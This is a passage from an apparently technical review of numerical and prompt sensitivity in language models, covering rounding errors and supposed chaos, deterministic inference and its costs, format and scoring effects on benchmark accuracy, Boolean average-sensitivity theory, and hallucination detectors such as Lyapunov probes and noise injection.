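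The main evidence for chaos is the size of the apparent slopes. Over a series of tiny steps, the median slope was zero in both models and both datasets, while the means ranged from 2.6 × 10⁵ to 8.84 × 10⁶. Rounding can produce these figures without exponential growth. If it makes the output jump by 10⁻⁴ when the input moves by 10⁻¹⁰, the apparent slope is a million. The same jump would add at most 0.1 to the slope if the input moved by 0.001.

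Rounding also explains why the median slope can be zero when the mean is so large. Suppose the input moves in 1,000 steps of 10⁻¹², and the output jumps by 10⁻⁴ on ten of them. The slope is zero on 990 steps and 10⁸ on the other ten, so the median is zero and the mean is a million.

The dependence on ε also suggests that rounding is the cause, as it did for the false exponents in some of Jones's early runs. Where rounding dominates, the apparent slope grows about tenfold each time ε is made ten times smaller. Islam and colleagues also found that the three ranges moved to much smaller values of ε in 64-bit arithmetic and to larger ones in BF16, as expected if the number format caused them.

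Researchers report an "avalanche effect" in the early layers, where a tiny difference either disappears or grows rapidly. Rounding can also make a difference grow. One changed entry contributes to thousands of sums in the next block, and some of those sums then round differently. The difference spreads until most entries have changed by about the size of their rounding errors, after which rounding no longer makes it grow.

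Another of their experiments separates the model's own sensitivity from the effect of rounding. They estimated the slope along Llama's most sensitive direction, where the singular value is 615. A single measurement gave more than 900, but averaging over ten slightly different inputs gave about 600. The estimate stayed near that value with up to 4,000 inputs, so the excess was rounding noise. A slope of 615 over 32 layers corresponds to growth by a factor of 1.22 per layer, which makes the model fairly steep in that direction but does not make it chaotic.

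Islam and colleagues also examined an embedding chosen because its two highest logits were almost equal. They changed it along two directions in steps of 10⁻¹⁰, up to 10⁻⁸ either way. The more likely token differed in 15 to 16 per cent of pairs of neighbouring grid cells, and each grid contained roughly 800 separate regions. They call this geometry fractal. However, even in the most sensitive direction, a change of 10⁻⁸ should move the hidden state by only about 6 × 10⁻⁶, much less than a rounding jump of 10⁻⁴. The map therefore mostly shows which way rounding broke the near-tie.

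This result also doesn't show how often such flips occur, because the researchers constructed the near-tie. In their tests on ordinary prompts, the average margin was between 0.54 and 0.98. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, the average and minimum margins matched to four decimal places, so the tiny changes barely affected the margin.

Islam and colleagues also attribute failures in multi-agent systems, where several language models work together, to numerical instability. They cite earlier reports that one such system, AutoGen, failed to converge on 23 per cent of tasks and that another, MetaGPT, gave irreproducible results on 31 per cent of planning tasks. But they did not run a multi-agent system themselves, and poor instructions or random sampling could also cause such failures. Repeating the tasks with and without reproducible arithmetic would show how much rounding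 contributes.

### How large could the errors become?

Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models*, proved an upper limit on the effect of rounding in one pass through a transformer. If all L layers are identical, the limit grows as

(1 + 4√d · s · κ)^L.

Here d is the number of entries in a token's vector, s measures the size of the two matrices that determine the attention scores, and κ is the condition number of their product (its largest singular value divided by its smallest). For d = 20 and the modest values s = κ = 1, each layer multiplies the limit by about 19. Over 40 layers, the limit grows by a factor of about 10⁵¹.

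The researchers also measured the errors in small transformers with 20-dimensional vectors and 40 identical layers, using random weights and simulated low precision. The mean error grew almost exponentially with depth, but a few very large errors raised it orders of magnitude above the median. When the researchers scaled up the product of the attention matrices, the measured error grew much more slowly than the limit can. It rose roughly in proportion to the scale after 10 layers and with the square of the scale after 20, while the limit can rise with the 10th and 20th powers.

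These random networks are poor guides to trained ones. Cooper and colleagues traced a case in Qwen3-4B that gives some idea of the difference. A discrepancy of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ between GPUs appeared in the first attention block, and the final logit margin differed by 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, about 60 times as much. New rounding errors in later layers may account for part of the increase. The comparison is rough because hidden states and logits have different scales, but the growth was far less than the worst-case formula allows.

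Budzinskiy and colleagues recommend calculating attention scores in higher precision than the rest of the network. This would reduce errors where the formula suggests they can grow fastest.

### What it costs to get the same answer every time

The simplest remedy is to use FP32 throughout, which Yuan and colleagues estimate doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, FP32 reduced the share of MATH500 problems with differing outputs from over 90 per cent to 2.2 per cent. LayerCast kept the share below 3.4 per cent while using 34 per cent less memory than FP32.

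Thinking Machines Lab instead fixed the order of addition so that it no longer depends on the batch size, a method called batch-invariant inference. All 1,000 texts about Feynman then came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after an improvement to the attention code. Developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, reduced the extra time to 34 per cent, compared with 61.5 per cent for the Thinking Machines version, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

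How much batch-invariant code slows a model depends heavily on the workload. *CoRun* (2026) found that it slowed some matrix multiplications by a factor of up to 36. In *LLM-42* (2026), adding a single request that needed a reproducible answer cut the whole batch's throughput by 56 per cent, because every request in the batch then had to use the slower code.

Both papers propose ways to avoid this penalty. *CoRun* pads batches to fixed sizes. Standard code usually gives a request the same result anywhere in a batch of a given size, so the server can keep most of that code. *LLM-42* generates text with the fast code, periodically checks it with a slower, reproducible calculation, and goes back if the two disagree. The server then needs to run the slower calculation only for users who request it.

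Batch-invariant inference does not guarantee the same answer on different types of GPU. Cooper and colleagues developed ReproFuse to make answers match across GPU types. It fixes the order of addition in matrix multiplications with the model's weights and avoids GPU units whose rounding is undocumented. Three types of GPU produced identical texts in 11 of 12 tests. In the other test, the texts differed on one problem because ReproFuse does not control the order of addition in attention. ReproFuse ran between 1.17 and 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

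By 2026, SGLang and vLLM, the two main open-source programs for running language models, both offered batch-invariant inference. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes it as off by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists support for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel GPUs, while earlier vLLM documentation listed only recent NVIDIA models. DeepSeek also built batch-invariant code into the training software for its V4 model, according to *Vosti* (2026).

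These options don't yet cover everything a server may vary. When *Vosti* changed batch sizes, how the server split prompts, and its reuse of stored text, the logits still differed in both programs. Different logits don't always change the text, but they do mean the calculations were not identical.

### Should the answer always be the same?

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that making language models deterministic does more harm than good. The "chaos" in the title refers to random variation, not to sensitivity in a deterministic system. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and a single fixed answer hides the rest. They report that tests using one greedy answer per prompt underestimate both what models can do and how often they fail. Methods that improve reasoning by generating several solutions and taking a vote also lose their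 benefit when all the solutions are the same.

The argument is strongest for safety testing. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of giving a dangerous answer, a single greedy run will probably miss it, but 300 random samples have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. A developer who tested only the greedy answer could wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

However, this is an argument against greedy decoding, not reproducible arithmetic. Joshi and colleagues distinguish intentional sampling from variation caused by hardware and batch sizes, and developers can control the two separately. SGLang's deterministic mode also works at temperatures above zero, using a seed, a number that determines the sequence of random draws. A developer can generate 300 different answers with 300 seeds, then reproduce the dangerous one exactly by reusing its seed.

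Rounding is also a poor substitute for sampling. If two tokens have probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, sampling at a temperature of 1 chooses the second 30 per cent of the time. Greedy decoding with rounding errors almost never does, because the tokens' logits differ by 0.85, which is usually too much for rounding to reverse. Rounding changes the answer only when the top tokens are nearly tied, and how often it does so depends on the server's load rather than on the model's uncertainty.

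Joshi and colleagues argue more convincingly that identical text shouldn't be the default goal, given what it takes to achieve. For many uses, only the meaning of an answer or the overall distribution of answers needs to stay stable. Yuan and colleagues likewise recommend measuring a model's ability by averaging over many random samples and reporting the uncertainty. They recommend FP32 when a single greedy run has to suffice. Debugging, unlike averaging, does require identical runs, because an engineer has to reproduce a fault to find its cause.

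In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own answers. The software that generates the answers often rounds differently from the software that updates the weights, so the model learns from answers generated with slightly different probabilities from its own. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed when nothing corrected for this mismatch. Training ran smoothly when the two programs gave bitwise identical results, and also when they didn't but a standard statistical correction was used.

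## How strongly do answers depend on small changes of wording or format?

An extra space or a synonym can change a language model's answer even when the question's meaning stays the same. Early studies found accuracy differences of more than 70 percentage points between equivalent prompts. Later work has attributed much of the variation to how researchers scored the answers.

### Why a changed word is not a small disturbance

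Changing even one token in a prompt replaces its embedding with a separate one, and that change is far too large to define a Lyapunov exponent. Adding a word also shifts every later token, and swapping two answer options replaces many tokens. A changed answer therefore shows that the model responds differently to two distinct inputs, but it doesn't measure how fast small differences grow.

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) treats the model as a function and uses a Taylor expansion to explain its sensitivity to prompt changes. The first-order term is the Jacobian multiplied by the change in the embeddings. This term approximates the change in output accurately only if the Jacobian stays much the same between the two prompts. For example, the map x → 3x² − 2x³ has zero slope at 0, so the first-order term is zero when x moves from 0 to 1, even though the output also moves from 0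 to 1. The stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found in hidden states suggest that language models can behave similarly.

Adding "not" to a question should usually reverse the answer, while adding a space should have no effect. Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question should change the letter the model gives, but not the option it chooses. Researchers do not always distinguish changes that should affect the answer from those that should not. Islam and colleagues cite a finding that "minor prompt perturbations" turned 13.78 per cent of correct answers into wrong ones, but the original study assigned the model a persona. Telling a model to play a role is a new instruction, so a different answer isn't necessarily a sign of instability.

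### Colons, capitals and stray spaces

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) used a formal grammar to vary only the format of a prompt, such as its separators, spacing, capital letters and numbering. They tested Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 on 53 tasks and measured the spread, the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst.

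With ten random prompt formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst accuracy was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap, 76 points, was in Llama-2-13B. In a task that asked the model to sort passages into four types of stereotype, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 per cent.

The spread also tends to grow as researchers try more formats. With 320 formats, Llama-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, while GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. If the accuracies of different formats follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected spread is about 9 points for 10 formats and about 17 for 320. The higher median for Llama-2-70B therefore doesn't show that it is more sensitive than the models tested with ten formats.

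Sclar and colleagues also tested whether accuracy changes smoothly with format. They made two small edits in a row and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about 33 per cent of cases, which is what you would expect if the three accuracies were in random order. They measured each accuracy on only 250 examples, so sampling noise may have hidden some regularity, but the result does not support the assumption that small changes of format have small effects.

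Each format changes the hidden states in a recognisable way across many different questions, even though its effect on the model's accuracy is hard to predict. Given the last layer's hidden states, a simple classifier could identify which of ten formats a prompt used with at least 98 per cent accuracy on every task.

In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) measured how many answers changed as well as accuracy. They gave 11 classification tasks to GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2 at a temperature of 0. Adding one space at the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of GPT-3.5's 11,000 answers, but accuracy only fell from 78.6 per cent to 78.5 or 78.4. If exactly 500 answers switched between right and wrong, a fall of 0.2 points would mean that about 261 became wrong and 239 became right. Rounding on OpenAI's servers, rather than the added space,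 may have caused some of these changes. Running the identical prompt several times could show whether answers change even without the space.

Larger changes had larger effects. Asking for a particular output format changed at least 10 per cent of answers. Llama-2-70B's accuracy was 65.2 per cent when it could answer in any format and 56.2 per cent when it had to answer in XML, a format for structured data.

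### How much of the effect comes from scoring?

A model can give the right answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise. If the reference answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", a program that counts matching words gives it half marks. A prompt that makes the model write "Fifty" then appears to lower its ability.

In Sclar and colleagues' results, the measured sensitivity to format depended on the scoring method. When they checked whether the model's output began with the expected answer, 24 per cent of single edits to the format changed accuracy by at least 5 points. When they checked whether the model gave the correct option the highest probability, only 11 per cent did.

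Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such scoring rules produce much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They compared conventional scoring with scoring by a second language model, which checked whether each answer matched the reference.

The difference was greatest for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Under conventional scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a language model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The judge also made the order of the models more consistent. For the four models that had both kinds of score, the average rank correlation between templates rose as follows, where 1 means that every template ranks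 the models identically:

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Two further results support their argument. On MATH, where the conventional program recognises equivalent expressions, sensitivity was low with both methods. For the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, scoring with the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 to 1.8 points, so the low figures aren't just due to newer models being more robust.

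However, the multiple-choice comparison changes more than the strictness of the scoring. The conventional method there compared the probabilities of the options instead of reading the model's answer. One template tells the model to reply "I have chosen option" followed by its choice, so comparing the options' probabilities directly after the prompt means comparing continuations that the model would rarely write. The result shows that these probabilities are a poor guide to what the model would answer. It doesn't show that strict matching rejected correct answers, which the researchers tested on other benchmarks. The same objection applies to the spreads of 76 and 87.6 points that Sclar and colleagues found in Llama 2, which also came from comparing probabilities. But they found even larger spreads when they checked how the model's output began.

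Stable accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers, as it did when Salinas and Morstatter added a space. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73 per cent of the questions, the answers were all correct or all incorrect, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence of stability. The choice of template still affected correctness for the other 27 per cent, and for 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A low rate of change per answer is enough to produce such figures. If each of the 12 answers had an independent 2.6 per cent chance of differing from the model's usual result, about 27 per cent of questions would be affected.

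The same arithmetic explains some of the most extreme results. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45.48 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes the benchmark used as measuring sensitivity question by question. Suppose a model has ten wordings of every question and an independent 5 per cent chance of error on each. It scores 95 per cent with any single wording. But if the worst wording is chosen separately for each question, it scores only 60 per cent, because that is the share of questions it gets right with all ten.

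Using a language model as judge adds another possible source of variation, because the judge also receives a prompt. Hua and colleagues found that their judge agreed closely with people (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and a second judge gave nearly the same results. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested which features of the wording of 50 judge prompts affected how well different judges agreed. Role, syntax, layout, length, choice of verb and brevity explained no more of the variation than random groupings of the prompts did, but the test was weak because the random groupings explained 26 to 48 per cent of the variation.

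### A test with checked paraphrases

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tried harder than most studies to ensure that its prompts were equivalent. Its benchmark asks models whether to attend first to a living being or to an object. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of 285 questions, with instructions to keep all the facts and the order of the options. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, then independently checked whether each rewrite kept the meaning and constraints, used natural English and really changed the wording. A rewrite had to pass every check from both models, and 262 did. The researchers also read 50 paraphrases and found no change of meaning.

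Across four models, the paraphrases caused no statistically reliable change in how often the model put the living being first. This suggests that careful rewording has little effect on the overall rate. But individual answers may have changed in ways that cancelled out, and with 262 questions a difference of a few points could go undetected. The study also used only one rewrite per question, so it cannot show how large an effect the worst wording would have.

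### Average sensitivity

Theorists have studied a simpler version of the question, in which the input is a string of bits and the smallest change is to flip one of them. The sensitivity of a function at a particular string is the number of single flips that change its output. The average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all strings of the same length:

as(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σₓ s(x, f),

where n is the number of bits and s(x, f) is the sensitivity at the string x.

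Two functions of three bits show the difference. Parity is whether the number of ones is even or odd. Flipping any bit changes it, so its sensitivity is 3 at every string. Majority is the more common bit. At 000 and 111, no single flip changes it, so its sensitivity is 0. At 001, flipping either of the first two bits changes the majority but flipping the last does not, so the sensitivity is 2. It is also 2 at the other five mixed strings, so the average sensitivity of majority is (2 × 0 + 6 × 2)/8 = 1.5.

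The gap in average sensitivity between parity and majority widens with input length. For 101 bits, parity's is 101 and majority's is about 8. A function that returns the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1 at any length.

Transformers learn majority well but struggle with parity. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains this by proving that a transformer with high average sensitivity to its input must also be sensitive to its weights. If the network is wide enough and its correct outputs are 1 and −1, then for very long inputs even a tiny random change to the weights produces a mean squared change in the output of at least about as(f)/n, where as(f) is the average sensitivity and n is the input length. This bound is 1 for parity, the same as if the output had dropped to 0, halfway between the two answers, but it approaches zero for majority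 as n grows. Training is therefore unlikely to find and keep the exact weights that parity needs.

Writing out intermediate steps makes parity much easier. If the model writes the running parity after each bit, each new token depends on only two earlier ones, the previous result and the next bit. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) notes that written reasoning greatly reduces sensitivity to the weights.

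The number of layers also matters. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) proves that a one-layer transformer has an average sensitivity of at most √n for inputs of length n, up to logarithmic factors, so it cannot compute parity for long inputs. The paper also constructs a four-layer transformer that can, so the bias of larger models toward insensitive functions comes from what they learn easily rather than from what they can represent.

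The preference for low sensitivity may also matter outside bit strings. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Vasudeva and colleagues extended the idea to other kinds of input and found that lower sensitivity correlated with better robustness and less dependence on exact weights. This correlation doesn't establish that low sensitivity makes a model robust.

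### Does one token matter more in a longer text?

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, showed that changing any one token except the last alters the final hidden state by at most a constant divided by n, the number of tokens. Islam and colleagues write twice that Hahn proved nearly the opposite, that the sensitivity of transformers grows exponentially with the length of the text.

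The reason is that attention has to share a total weight of one among all the tokens. If every attention score lies between −A and A, no token can receive a weight of more than

e^(2A)/(n − 1).

With A = 2 and 10,001 tokens, this limit on the weight is about 0.5 per cent. The changed token can therefore have only a small direct effect on any other position, and Hahn shows that the effect remains proportional to 1/n after any fixed number of layers. The constant of proportionality contains exponentials involving the size of the attention scores and the number of layers. With A = 10, the limit on the weight is above 1 until the text reaches about 485 million tokens, so it does not constrain the weight in shorter texts.

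Islam and colleagues' mistake affects the background to their argument but not their measurements. Hahn's result does not contradict the finding by Jaca and colleagues that the spectral norm of attention grew with the square root of the number of tokens, because Hahn changed only one token, while the spectral norm allows all of them to change at once.

Real transformers can also escape Hahn's limit. Hahn and Rofin point out that it applies to models without layer normalization, and layer normalization can magnify a small difference. Attention scores that rise with the length of the text have a similar effect. If one token's score exceeds all the others by ln n, where n is the number of tokens, that token receives about half the total weight however long the text is. This lets a transformer return the first bit of a long string, which the limit would seem to rule out. The theory in *Understanding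 the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) predicts that transformers cannot learn this function, but in the paper's experiments they learned it at practical lengths.

Low average sensitivity is compatible with large effects of prompt format for three reasons. First, a function with low average sensitivity can still be very sensitive on particular strings. The majority of 101 bits has an average sensitivity of only 8, but if there are 51 ones and 50 zeros, flipping any of the 51 ones changes the result. Similarly, if a prompt leaves two answers almost tied, a small edit can change which one the model gives. Second, Sclar and colleagues' edits changed more than one token, because the format recurs in every solved example. Third, their edits often changed the text just before the answer, where the last token may be a colon, and Hahn's proof does not cover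 changes to the last token.

### Voting and training

One remedy is to ask the same question in several ways and take the most common answer. Salinas and Morstatter tried this with different output formats:

| Model | Average of single formats | Best single format | Vote over formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 43.2% | 46.1% | 48.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 56.2% | 57.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 63.4% | 68.8% | 69.3% |
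| GPT-3.5 | 76.3% | 79.6% | 79.9% |

The averages are calculated from their results. Voting beat the average format by 3 to 6 points, but the best single format by no more than 2.4. It needed six or seven answers per question, so a user who already knew a good format would have to generate several times as many answers for a small gain. Some of the gain may come from voting itself rather than from varying the format, since voting over several random samples from a single prompt can also improve accuracy. Voting is also harder to apply to essays and other long answers, which rarely match exactly.

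Consistency training is meant to remove this sensitivity from the model. The model receives two versions of a question, and a penalty proportional to the difference between its two sets of answer probabilities is added to the usual training loss. A model could minimize the penalty alone by giving the same answer to every question, so the usual loss has to be kept. The method also depends on good paraphrases, because if the two versions differ in meaning, the model learns to ignore a distinction that matters.

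*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) describes a related approach, which trains the model on multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended versions of the same question. The benefits of this training may not extend to new wordings. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites evidence that models trained to follow instructions still do worse when a valid instruction uses phrasing absent from their training. A fair test would therefore use new phrasings. It would also include pairs of questions that look similar but need different answers.

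### What a reliability test should report

*POSIX* (2024) proposes an index of prompt sensitivity and notes that the documents accompanying new models often omit the topic. No single number, including accuracy on one prompt, is enough to fill that gap. For example, a model that always chooses option A has no spread in accuracy across prompts and never changes its answer, but it is right only a quarter of the time on a balanced four-option test.

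| What to report | How to measure it | What it misses on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Average over equivalent prompts | Differences between prompts |
| Spread | Standard deviation, plus the best and worst prompts and the number tried | Changed answers that cancel out |
| Changes between prompts | Share of questions answered differently under two wordings | Whether the wording caused the change |
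| Changes between repeated runs | The same share for two runs of one prompt | Any effect of wording |

The rate at which answers differ between wordings should be compared with the rate at which they differ between runs of the same wording. If two wordings give different answers to 8 per cent of questions, and two runs of the same wording differ on 3 per cent, wording accounts for roughly 5 of the 8 percentage points. Researchers should also report how they scored the answers and checked that the prompts were equivalent.

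Testing 320 prompt formats on 2,500 questions would take 800,000 answers, but Sclar and colleagues estimated the spread to within 2 points with 5 per cent of that number. Their method tries every format on a few questions, then uses most of the remaining answers to test those that seem likely to be the best or worst. For GPT-3.5, this cost less than $10 per task on average. They add that someone building a product around one fixed prompt may only need to know how well that prompt works.

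## Does internal instability cause or reveal hallucination?

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its source. Some researchers link hallucinations to instability inside the model, but they use the idea to support three different claims:

- **Instability causes false statements.** To show this, researchers would have to make a model more or less sensitive without changing its knowledge or confidence, and find that its error rate changed.
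- **Instability accompanies false statements and so helps detect them.** A correlation is enough here, but it should hold on new datasets and add something to simpler measures of uncertainty, such as token probabilities.
- **One false statement leads to more.** Researchers could test this by planting a true or a false statement in otherwise identical answers and comparing what follows. Exponential growth would also require the effect to get larger with each later statement.

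We should expect instability and hallucination to be correlated even if instability doesn't cause hallucination, because missing knowledge can produce both. When a model hasn't learned a fact, it often spreads its probability over several answers, with small logit margins between them. A slight disturbance can then change which answer it gives, and most of those answers are false.

### Lyapunov Probes

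Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, divide a model's hidden states into three regions. In one, the model answers correctly even under small disturbances. In another, it reliably responds that it doesn't know. They expect most hallucinations to occur in the third, an unstable boundary between the other two.

Their detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's hidden states. It predicts whether the model can answer a question correctly, and it works as follows:

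1. Run the question through the model and record the hidden states at an early, a middle and a late layer.
2. Disturb the question or the hidden states in increasing steps. Some disturbances swap a word for another of the same grammatical class, insert random tokens or alter the sentence structure. Others add random noise to the hidden states.
3. Measure the size of each disturbance as δ, the cosine distance between the original and disturbed hidden states.
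4. Give the probe the hidden states from the three layers and the number δ. A small transformer combines the layers, and a three-layer network turns the result into a confidence V between 0 and 1.
5. Train the probe to minimize

loss = classification loss + λ · average of max(0, ∂V/∂δ).

The classification loss compares V with the correct label (1 if the model can answer the question, 0 if not) when δ is zero. The other term, the stability constraint, penalizes the probe if its confidence rises with the disturbance. If V falls from 0.80 to 0.75 as δ rises from 0 to 0.1, the slope is negative and there is no penalty. If V rises to 0.82 instead, the slope is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.2λ. Training starts with the classification loss alone, then gradually increases λ.

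Luan and colleagues tested the probe on TriviaQA and PopQA (factual questions), CoQA (questions within a conversation) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects). They compared it with an ordinary probe without the stability constraint, the probability of the answer's tokens, token probabilities from a smaller model, and the model's stated confidence. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, with the ordinary probe's score first and the Lyapunov Probe's second. A perfect detector scores 100 and a random one scores the percentage of positive cases, so scores on different datasets aren't comparable.

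| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | CoQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 76.0 → 83.1 | 61.9 → 63.4 | 72.3 → 76.1 | 33.6 → 33.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 78.8 → 86.5 | 60.8 → 67.1 | 80.7 → 81.3 | 79.3 → 80.0 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 74.5 → 79.5 | 64.4 → 64.0 | 88.3 → 89.0 | 87.4 → 87.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 63.3 → 65.5 | 60.5 → 61.2 | 65.4 → 66.0 | 24.8 → 25.1 |

Luan and colleagues report an average improvement of 6.2 per cent over ordinary probes, but the average gain in these 16 comparisons is only 2.3 points. The gain is 5.5 points on TriviaQA and averages 1.3 on the other datasets. In two models that also accept images, the average gain on four further datasets was 2.0 points. Ordinary probes beat the other methods by a wide margin in most cases, so most of the detector's success comes from training a classifier on hidden states.

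The best evidence for the stability constraint is an experiment on TriviaQA that removed one component at a time. Without the constraint, the score fell by 3.0 to 5.3 points. But removing the disturbed data had little effect in three of the four models, and two of them scored slightly higher without it. If the probe detected hallucinations from the way a model responds to disturbances, removing the disturbances should have lowered every model's score. The constraint may instead help by reducing overfitting. One could test this by replacing δ with a random number and requiring the probe's confidence to fall as that number rises. If the scores improved just as much, the gain would not come from stability.

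Luan and colleagues trained probes on TriviaQA and tested them on CoQA and PopQA. These probes scored 5 to 21 points lower than probes trained on the test datasets, but 11 to 35 points higher than the best method that doesn't use hidden states. The experiment did not include an ordinary probe for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the stability constraint helps on unseen data. *CrossHallu* (2026) describes a broader test of whether internal signals of hallucination transfer to other languages and subjects. Its signals include how much the hidden states change from one layer to the next, measured with no added disturbance.

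### Does the probe measure stability?

The probe is named after Lyapunov functions, which assign a number to each state that falls as the system approaches equilibrium. It does not measure a Lyapunov exponent. For example, x² is a Lyapunov function for the map x → 0.5x because it falls to a quarter of its value at every step. The probe's confidence falls as the disturbance gets larger, not as time passes, so the constraint does not show whether a disturbance grows or shrinks in later layers.

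Luan and colleagues confirmed that the probe's confidence falls smoothly as δ increases. In Qwen-3-4B it fell from 0.80 to 0.50, while the confidence of ordinary probes fluctuated. They take this as evidence that the probe has captured the language model's stability, but the training loss rewards this behaviour directly. A probe that returned 0.8 − 0.3δ for every question would pass the same test, whatever the language model did. The paper describes the probe's input as the original hidden states plus δ, so the probe could learn to respond to the value of δ alone.

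The probe's confidence can't be a measure of stability for another reason. According to the researchers, a model that reliably says it doesn't know is in a stable region, but the loss trains the probe to give low confidence there because the model can't answer the question.

A direct test of their hypothesis would compare how much small disturbances grow when a model answers a question correctly and when it answers incorrectly. For example, researchers could calculate the spectral norm of the whole stack of layers for each question. They would have to compare questions with similar logit margins, since a small margin alone makes an answer easy to change.

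### Disagreement in meaning

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, detects uncertainty by asking a model the same question several times. It samples the answers at random, groups those with the same meaning and calculates

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the probability of meaning group c. The original method adds up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in each group. A simpler version uses each group's share of the answers.

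Suppose a model gives five answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?": "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The city of Canberra", "Sydney" and "It is Sydney". The two meaning groups have shares of 0.6 and 0.4, so

SE = −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.67.

If we treated each wording as a separate answer, the entropy would be ln 5, or about 1.61. It would still be 1.61 if all five answers named Canberra in different words, but the semantic entropy would then be zero, because grouping by meaning keeps differences in wording alone from counting as uncertainty.

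Semantic entropy has two obvious failures as a method. It is zero if all five answers are Sydney, even when Sydney is wrong. It can also be high when every answer is right. If the question is "Name a French composer" and the answers are Ravel, Debussy and Satie in equal numbers, semantic entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10.

Semantic entropy doesn't measure instability either. A model could give Canberra a probability of 60 per cent and Sydney 40 per cent, and keep those probabilities when someone rewords the question or adds noise to its hidden states. The model would be stable, yet its semantic entropy would be 0.67.

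### Adding noise to the hidden states

In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) draw a random vector for each sampled answer and add it to the activations inside the model's feed-forward blocks, usually in about the top third of the layers. They use the same vector in all of these layers and for every generated token, because independent noise in different layers might cancel out in the residual stream. After generating ten answers this way, they calculate the entropy of the final answers. They count a question as a hallucination if the most common answer is wrong, so their results also cover ordinary mistakes in arithmetic.

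With greedy decoding, the noise was the only source of variation, and answers varied more on questions where the most common answer was wrong. The researchers then combined noise with random sampling. They also tried shuffling the worked examples in the prompt. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The score is the chance, in per cent, that a wrong answer has higher entropy than a correct one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

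| Added to random sampling | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5 | 70.7 | 77.4 |
| Shuffled examples | 76.1 | 72.1 | 78.3 |
| Noise in the layers | 82.7 | 72.8 | 78.5 |
| Both | 82.8 | 73.0 | 79.2 |

Across six models, noise raised the score by an average of 4.6 points on GSM8K, 2.0 on CSQA (multiple-choice questions that test common sense) and 1.1 on TriviaQA. Liu and colleagues suggest that the effect is larger on the first two because the models reason in several steps, which lets uncertainty accumulate. Noise also raised the score for semantic entropy in Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, from 75.7 to 77.2. A simpler measure based on token probabilities did better there, scoring 79.3 without noise and 79.9 with it.

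These scores are not comparable with those for Lyapunov Probes, which were calculated using a different measure. A probe has to be trained on labelled examples, but it can then classify a question from the model's hidden states. Noise injection needs no training, but the model has to generate several answers, and Liu and colleagues used separate questions to choose the amount of noise.

Their results support using sensitivity as a warning sign, but not the claim that sensitivity causes errors. On GSM8K, the noise that improved detection in Llama-2-7B left the model's accuracy almost unchanged, at 24.1 per cent with noise and 23.6 per cent without. Accuracy was measured on the most common of ten answers, so the noise could still have made some individual answers worse. The results also do not demonstrate exponential growth, because the method adds fresh noise at every token and could change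 an answer without any growth from one token to the next.

### False answers that stay the same

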